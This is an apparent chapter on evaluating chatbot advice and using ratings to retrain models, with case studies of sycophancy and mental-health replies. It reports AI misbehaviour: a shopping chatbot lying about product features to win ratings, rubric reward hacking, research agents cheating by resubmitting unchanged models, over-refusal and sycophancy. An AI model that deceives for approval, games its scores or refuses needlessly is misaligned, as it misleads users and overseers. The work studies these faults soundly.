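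The human standard can shift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched practitioners build model judges and described "criteria drift", in which grading outputs changes the criteria people are using to grade them. A counsellor might start out penalising any chatbot that gives an opinion, then read twenty evasive replies and decide that a frank opinion is sometimes better. Her early and late labels would then follow different criteria, and a judge compared with both would seem less accurate than it is. She should settle the criteria on a pilot set, then relabel anything she graded before they changed.

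Some items have more than one defensible rating. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman, "I'd probably talk to him before deciding anything." A careful rater could say that this makes her decision for her, or that it doesn't, but a form with two boxes forces the rater to choose. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that people and models may resolve such cases differently, which distorts the comparison between them. They propose asking raters to tick every rating they consider reasonable. A developer can then avoid marking a judge down for a verdict that a careful person would also accept. In their experiments, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with these fuller answers.

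### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Simulated users tend to be more articulate and polite than real people. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatical paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then prompted the simulated users to match each persona's style and to leave if the conversation wasn't useful, and many left in apparent frustration. This may be closer to real behaviour, but only a comparison with real conversations could show whether the instruction made them leave too readily.

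In the validation study, which used an earlier set of ten personas, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 3 out of 5. The score varied with the model playing the user, averaging 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.2 for Gemini 3. Disclosure was a more serious problem. The researchers had told each simulated user to reveal a little, a moderate amount or a lot about any suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance. The benchmark may therefore have included fewer users who hide their distress than its designers intended, and these are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

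Simulated users can make a chatbot look better than it is if they disclose more than real people do. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, real participants often left out symptoms, and tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with people. Similarly, a model playing a woman who is afraid of her boyfriend might say so in its first message, when a real woman would mention only a forgotten birthday. The chatbot would then get credit for responding to the danger without having had to discover it.

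Developers can write personas that withhold such a fact unless the chatbot asks, and check the transcripts to confirm that the personas withheld it. They can also compare the length, tone and openness of simulated messages with real ones, as Transluce did with anonymised data on how people use ChatGPT and Claude. A developer without access to real conversations could recruit a few dozen people to talk to the chatbot about their own quarrels, and see whether it asks them the same questions it asked the simulated users.

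## Turning evaluation results into a training signal

A developer that trusts its raters and judges can use their verdicts to change the model. Suppose a counsellor compares two replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend and prefers the balanced one to the flattering one. The developer could train a reward model on that choice and thousands of others, write the counsellor's reasons into a rubric, or add those reasons to the chatbot's instructions. These methods require different information from the evaluation, and some change behaviour far more than others.

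### Reward models

Developers train a reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all their preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the rater made.

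Suppose the reward model at first scores the balanced reply 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0, although the counsellor preferred the balanced one. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted probability of the counsellor's choice is σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. After training, the balanced reply scores, say, 1.2 and the flattering one 0.4. The difference is then 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The reward model may have learned to favour careful questions, or just longer replies.

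The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is a reply that the chatbot writes, and E means the average over many prompts and replies. π is the chatbot in training, represented by the probabilities it gives to possible replies, and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the replies the chatbot now writes, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

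Suppose the starting model writes only these two replies, the balanced one 30% of the time and the flattering one 70%. With the rewards above and β = 0.5, the possible results include these:

| Share of balanced replies | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no training) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 68% | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Always giving the balanced reply earns the most reward, but after the penalty it scores lower than no training at all. The score is highest when 68% of replies are balanced. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the general solution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, 99.9% of replies would be balanced. A developer should choose such a low β only if it trusts the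 reward model, because training will act just as strongly on the model's wrong scores.

Reward modelling usually needs many judgements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite about 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The judgements also have to cover the kinds of reply that the chatbot will write later in training, which may be unlike any the raters saw. In return, developers get a separate model that they can test before using it to train the chatbot, for instance by checking whether it scores flattering replies with a factual error above blunt, accurate ones.

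### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert derives it by turning the general solution around. If the best possible chatbot multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, then the change in a reply's probability reveals its reward:

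r(x, y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant comes from the rescaling. It is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels out when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of the balanced reply from 30% to 68% and lowers that of the flattering one from 70% to 32%. With β = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × log(0.68/0.30) = 0.41 and the second is 0.5 × log(0.32/0.70) = −0.39. The difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, the same as the reward model's loss for this pair.

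DPO is simpler to run and uses the same kind of data. But it usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so nothing scores the new kinds of reply that the chatbot begins to write. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the change in the preferred reply's log-probability and the change in the rejected reply's. The loss can therefore fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to replies that no rater has judged. A researcher's proposal in the study by Chen and colleagues cites a case in which training on a small set of pairs moved behaviour the wrong way, cutting a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

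### Rubric rewards

A model judge's rubric score can also serve directly as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way. One of their medical prompts gave a patient's blood results and asked how much sodium bicarbonate to administer in the first four hours. The reply had to apply the correct formula, recommend a safe dose, and explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A language model wrote these criteria from a reference answer.

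The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt and was trained with group relative policy optimisation, which compares each reply's reward with the group's average. For example, if a group had only four replies, scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average would be 0.4. Training would make the last reply more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two would have no effect.

Chatbots trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than chatbots trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice science test the gain was up to 7%. A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations as the test, suggests where the improvement came from:

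| What the chatbot learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 more. Much of the benefit therefore came from the knowledge in the reference answers. A rubric may help less with relationship advice, where there is no agreed answer.

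In the main HealthBench result, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the test, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of three stronger judges and found that it agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

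About a third of the wrong credits occurred when a criterion had two requirements and the reply met only one. Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors by putting one requirement in each criterion. But a better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's replies even to those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) improved both the criteria and the scoring. Three models from different companies each drafted criteria for a prompt, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed. The judge gave +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, so a false statement scored lower than an omission. When all eight replies to a prompt received the same reward, comparing their rewards gave no training signal, so a judge compared the replies in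 pairs instead. It saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted.

This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a harder part of HealthBench, from 6.3 to 39.0, with a different judge from the one used in training. Training with rubrics from a single model raised the score only to between 23.6 and 26.0, although Zhu and colleagues ran each version of the training just once. The model's score on a writing benchmark also rose, from 82.6 to 88.8, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.3 to 74.7.

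On HealthBench-Hard, the trained model even outscored GPT-5 Mini, which scored 37.7 and was one of the models that had drafted the training criteria. On MedXpertQA, a test of medical knowledge and reasoning, the trained model scored 17.0, barely above its 16.6 before training and far below GPT-5 Mini's 45.1. The training therefore seems to have improved how the model writes medical replies much more than its knowledge of medicine.

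Having experts write a new rubric for every prompt is expensive. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria into 29 reusable ones and had a model pick those relevant to each prompt. Chatbots trained on these did about as well as those trained on the physicians' original criteria. Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

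### Feedback from written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaces many human comparisons with a model's judgements. A grader model compares two replies against a written principle, such as respect for users' right to make their own decisions, and picks the one that fits better. Its choices form preference pairs, which are used to train a reward model with the same loss as human choices. Studies cited in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that model feedback works about as well as human feedback.

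Most of the human judgement in this route comes before the grading. People write the principles, decide which takes priority when they conflict, and choose the prompts. They also influence the grader, which learned from human writing and usually from human ratings. A preference that raters share, such as for hedged answers, can therefore carry over into the grader's verdicts. In Anthropic's original version, people still compared replies for helpfulness, and the model judged only harmlessness. After training, people can check a sample of the grader's verdicts and test the finished chatbot.

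However, people no longer judge most individual pairs, so errors are more likely to be systematic. If 100 raters each read "respect her right to decide" a little differently, their misreadings partly cancel out, but a single model grader that interprets the phrase as "never give an opinion" will apply that reading to every pair. The developer should therefore validate the grader like any other model judge, including on cases where the user asks for an opinion.

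General principles may also be too vague to distinguish between good replies. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that general criteria can still work if the grader uses only those relevant to the case.

### Judging after the outcome

All these methods reward a reply for how it looks at the time. Liang and colleagues point out that a rater who predicts whether advice will help relies partly on what the chatbot has just said, so a chatbot can get a better rating by making the rater too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose letting raters judge after they have seen what happened, and simulating the consequences when waiting for real ones would be slow or unethical.

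Their main test was a shopping chatbot. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. The user asks questions and decides whether to buy. In ordinary training, the user rates the chatbot at this point, while in hindsight training the user rates it after learning whether the product has the feature. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the users, supplied the outcomes and gave the ratings, producing 11,000 preference pairs. The researchers also tested chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses.

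A utility score measured how well each user did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose.

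The researchers then recruited 200 people to try shopping chatbots trained in the two ways, both with DPO:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have found them almost equal, because the difference appeared only once people learned what they had bought.

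The people in this study were real, but their purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. The training relied entirely on simulated people. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't change it by misleading the user. This removes one incentive to deceive, but the simulator's mistakes remain. The simulator could look up a television's resolution in a table, but for the woman's quarrel it would have to predict her boyfriend's reaction from her side of the story alone. If it predicted that frank talks usually go well, training would teach the chatbot to recommend them, including to people with violent partners. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations that unfold in many stages will need a more elaborate simulation.

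For relationship advice, a developer could combine simulated users' judgements with a smaller set of judgements from real users some months after the advice. If the simulated users approve of advice that real users regret, the developer should correct the simulator before training on it further.

### Lighter routes

A developer can sometimes improve replies without reinforcement learning by having the chatbot write several replies to each message and sending the one that a judge scores highest. If 30% of the chatbot's replies are balanced and the judge always recognises them, choosing from four gives a balanced reply 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and choosing from sixteen does so over 99% of the time. But this makes users wait longer and raises the developer's computing costs, and the judge can't pick a kind of reply that the chatbot never writes.

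Another way to use evaluation results is to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning, keeping only the examples that score well. This needs only a verdict on each example, but imitation alone may change little. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, imitating expert answers gave the lowest score. In a test on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues, methods limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Adding a term that kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run of the search.

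The quickest change is to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. A developer can test or withdraw a new prompt within a day. But longer prompts aren't always better. GPT-5 scored 0.486 on tasks with health data when Yang and colleagues put all 29 of their criteria in its prompt, and 0.597 when they included only the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues' human participants drew on earlier work in which an instruction to be honest raised a model's honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points. A developer can make such an effect last by generating replies with the instruction in the prompt, then fine-tuning the model on those replies with the instruction removed.

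### Ten failures and an automated search

The same study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested how far training can reduce an alignment failure once researchers can measure it well. It covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, inventing facts and leaking private information, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, with five agents working on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

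Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while the best for sycophancy closed 26%. Sycophancy about personal conflicts was among the harder faults to fix. The best method closed 33% of the gap on a benchmark of Reddit posts about such conflicts, compared with 68% on a test of feedback on users' work.

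The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

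The quality of the measurement made a large difference. When the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), they closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another. In a similar test on jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), many of the highest-scoring methods worked by making the model refuse too much. One left it answering only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusal caught these methods. A developer training a chatbot not to make decisions for users would likewise need to check that it still gives an opinion when asked.

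For all ten failures, even the successful methods lowered scores for following instructions, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. The study's check on general ability missed these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated behaviour audit, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its methods, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

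*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on problems where people struggle to judge the work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Relationship advice is also somewhat hard to judge. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods in two days because each score arrived quickly. If each score required asking users six months later whether the advice had helped, a team testing one method at a time could try only two a year.

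## Two cases of measuring, retraining and measuring again

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of measuring a fault in how their model treats people, retraining the model and measuring again. Anthropic worked on sycophancy in personal advice, and OpenAI worked on replies to people in mental distress. Both reported large improvements from one version of the model to the next, but neither reported what happened to users afterwards.

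### Anthropic and personal guidance

Anthropic published its study in April 2026. In one of its examples of sycophancy, which is close to the break-up case, a model hears only one side and agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the classifier, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear.

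In a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, the researchers found nearly 38,000 that asked for guidance. The sycophancy rates given earlier (9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality) come from these conversations.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, especially when it has heard only one side.

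However, more frequent pushback explains very little of the high rate for relationships. At those rates, the extra 6 percentage points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy (0.06 × 9). Either pushback has a much stronger effect when the subject is a relationship, or something else matters more, such as hearing only one side of the story. Part of the link between pushback and sycophancy follows from how sycophancy is defined, since Claude can only abandon its position under challenge if someone challenges it.

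For training, the researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios that used them. For example, a woman might respond to a balanced reply with ten more complaints about her boyfriend, to test whether Claude still takes into account that it hasn't heard his side. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution.

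Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The researchers gave the new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded what it wrote next. Avoiding sycophancy is harder here than in a new conversation, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. If an older model had told the woman that her boyfriend was manipulative, the new one would have to take back what looks like its own judgement.

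On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new scenarios covered only relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

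Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between generations of a model and it had no version trained without the data. The automated graders may have made mistakes, and people checked only a small subset of the grades. The transcripts don't show how users acted on the advice.

Other evidence about Opus 4.7 is less favourable. According to a news report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic's own expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the fault that the training scenarios targeted. Its sycophancy score on Petri 2.0, Anthropic's automated audit, was very similar to those of earlier Claude models. The audit covers much more than relationship advice, so it could miss an improvement there, but it gives no sign that sycophancy halved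 overall.

### Retesting on conversations that went wrong

An earlier model shows how much the result can depend on the test. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in an automated audit (lower is better). But when Opus 4.5 had to continue older conversations, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time because its training had emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive. The classifier in the guidance study mostly rewards disagreement, so a lower sycophancy rate could be partly due to the model objecting too much.

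The same method gave much better results for conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. These tests measure how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes, but not how often it would make such mistakes itself, because a conversation it had handled from the start might never have reached that point.

Selecting conversations that went badly creates a further difficulty. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of conversations about parents and 30% of conversations about partners, and the two subjects are equally common. Its overall rate is 20%. A researcher keeps only the conversations in which it flattered the user, so a quarter of them are about parents and three-quarters about partners. If the same model answers these again, it will flatter the user in

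0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

of them. The rate has fallen from 100% to 25% without any retraining.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) observed such a drop in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm after using chatbots, and had various models write new replies at each point. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, 62.2% of which showed the sycophantic behaviours they were looking for. When GPT-4o answered again, the figure was 35.5%. Moore and colleagues expected a fall because they had selected conversations for being harmful. They add that the original chats may have included instructions or memories of earlier chats that were missing from the rerun.

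A developer should therefore compare the new model with a rerun of the old one, as Anthropic appears to have done, but this doesn't remove all of the bias. Suppose a new model has the opposite weakness and flatters users in 30% of conversations about parents and 10% of those about partners. Its overall rate is still 20%, but its rate on the selected conversations is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. It seems to have cut flattery by 40% because the test overrepresents the topic on which the old model flattered most. This could have inflated Anthropic's result if many of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6. Choosing conversations by topic, whether or not they went badly, would avoid the problem, and Anthropic did something similar in its December test of sycophancy.

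Short extracts can also make a model look safer than it is. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies when it had up to 20 messages of history, and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. *DelusionEval* can't confirm the halving Anthropic reported, because it includes Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 told users that they or their ideas had grand significance less often than Sonnet 4.6 did (22.3% against 29.6%), but expressed friendship for users more often (40.8% against 30.8%).

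### OpenAI and sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. The company maps possible harms, begins to measure them, has outside experts review its definitions, reduces the risks through training and product changes, and keeps measuring. For each kind of problem, it writes a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what good and bad replies look like.

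More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal replies for training, and others analysed or rated the model's replies or gave general advice. OpenAI released the retrained version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and reported these figures:

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
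| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The 0.07% in the first column covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change substantially, because when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

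*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, estimates the prevalence of AI-related psychosis at 0.013% and says this converges with OpenAI's figure. But the two figures can't confirm each other, because the study counted only cases in patients diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI counted possible signs among users in a given week.

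The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they called a reply undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they did so for half of the replies, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they did so for a fifth. OpenAI doesn't mention hiding from the clinicians which model had written a reply, a precaution Bentley and colleagues took when they validated VERA-MH.

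The automated results look much better than the clinicians'. In the first column, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a cut of 39%. The baselines differ, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But selection probably played a part too. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, so the August version started with a low score.

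The addendum also contains two older tests on self-harm, where the gains were smaller. Failure rates fell by a little under half on both, from 12.6% to 6.7% on one and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the other. Accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

The figures for real use are hard to attribute to training, because ChatGPT changed in other ways in the same weeks. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced parental controls and a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By late September OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI links the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both additional safeguards and the improved model.

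### What later tests found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence that the model itself changed. A language model played a trusting user easily drawn into delusions or conspiracy theories, and talked for 20 turns with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides to developers as a match for ChatGPT. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

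The timing fits OpenAI's update. The developer version probably doesn't use ChatGPT's routing system, so retraining is a more likely explanation than routing. But a GPT-5 model graded both sets of conversations, so the grades may reflect OpenAI's view of a good reply.

The team found that GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT than in the developer version. Its average score for helpful behaviour there was 3.22 per turn, compared with 5.05 in the developer version, and it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The sycophancy figure is rough because the two human graders often disagreed about what counted as sycophantic (kappa = 0.20). A developer or outside researcher who tests only the developer version may therefore overestimate how well GPT-5 behaves in ChatGPT.

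More recent OpenAI models have improved further. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 36.7% for the rerun of GPT-4o. It discouraged self-harm in 70.0%, compared with 30.0%. GPT-5.4 came out months after the October update, so the improvement can't all be attributed to that update.

A newer model can be better at one part of the problem and worse at another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), scores for detecting a crisis in mental health conversations rose from 8.03 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, the safety score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. The result is a reason to score detection and advice separately, although GPT-5-mini isn't the model that OpenAI retrained in October.

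OpenAI later found weaknesses that its first tests had missed. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. If this means the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before. The new test must have been much harder than the old one, and the earlier 95% didn't mean the problem was nearly solved.

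The same update gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. OpenAI also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025), a blog post by authors who had written about chatbots and suicide for a medical ethics journal, calls the problem systemic in current language models and argues that adding clinicians to the training process doesn't go far enough. The measured gains are evidence that clinicians help, but they don't answer this objection, because about half to three-fifths of the undesired replies remained in the October ratings.

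### Who set the standard and who checked it

In both cases the developer wrote the standard. Anthropic wrote both the constitution that the training grader applied and the criteria for sycophancy. OpenAI had outside clinicians review its taxonomies, which makes the taxonomies more likely to reflect professional practice. Neither company reports asking users in these situations what a good reply would have been.

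The graders used in training and testing were only partly independent. At Anthropic, both were Claude models, though one assessed how well replies followed the constitution and the other looked for sycophancy. The training conversations were also invented, while the test conversations were real. These differences make it less likely that Opus 4.7 had merely learned to score well with one grader. But if Claude models are too easily convinced by a sympathetic one-sided story, both graders would miss the same mistakes. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. This shows that a model can follow its developer's standard closely, but not whether the standard is right for the woman asking about her boyfriend.

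OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. Clinicians from one network wrote ideal replies and rated the results, so the raters may have favoured replies that resembled their own or their colleagues'. Still, people had a larger role in OpenAI's final check than in Anthropic's, where their role was small. Either company could strengthen its result by hiring counsellors who had no part in the training to judge replies from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote them.

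### Testing for cause and benefit

To find out whether the training scenarios caused the improvement, Anthropic could train two versions of the new model that differ only in whether they learn from the scenarios. Suppose Opus 4.6 is sycophantic in 24% of test conversations, the new model without the scenarios in 16%, and the new model with them in 12%. The rate has halved, but the scenarios account for only 4 of the 12 points. Ideally, Anthropic would train each version several times, because results vary between runs. Repeating a large model's full training would be very expensive, but a developer could compare versions of a smaller model or repeat only the last stage. Anthropic has run broadly similar experiments in other research, varying the synthetic documents used to fine-tune a model.

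OpenAI could run an experiment comparing the old and new models, each with and without routing. This would show how much of the fall in bad replies came from training, how much came from routing, and whether the two together did more than either alone.

Neither experiment would show that users benefited. This matters to many people. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice, and that both companies acknowledge that overly categorical replies can inflame conflicts. Anthropic plans to interview people after they receive guidance. Interviews could reveal unexpected harms, but without a comparison group they can't show what would have happened with the old model.

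A developer could get a comparison group by releasing the new model in stages and choosing at random who receives it first. Some months later, it could survey people in both groups who had sought relationship advice, using the follow-up questions suggested earlier, such as whether the decision felt like their own. Detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations would require nearly 1,600 people per group, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

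If clinicians consider a model safer, it would be hard to justify withholding it for months from people in a mental health crisis. A delay of a week or two might be acceptable if the release had to be gradual anyway. That would be long enough to find out whether more people contacted a friend or a helpline, but not whether they were better off in the long run.

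## When training raises the score but not what it stands for

A developer that repeatedly measures and retrains a model can keep raising its score after users have stopped benefiting. This is called over-optimisation, where further training on a proxy raises the score while the quality the proxy stands for stalls or falls.

Suppose a reward model has learned from counsellors' choices that good replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend include careful questions. Among the chatbot's usual replies, those with more questions are better, so the reward model works well. But training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, which may be a reply with twelve questions and no advice. The counsellors never saw a reply like that, so the reward model didn't learn from their choices to give it a low score.

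### A true score that rises and then falls

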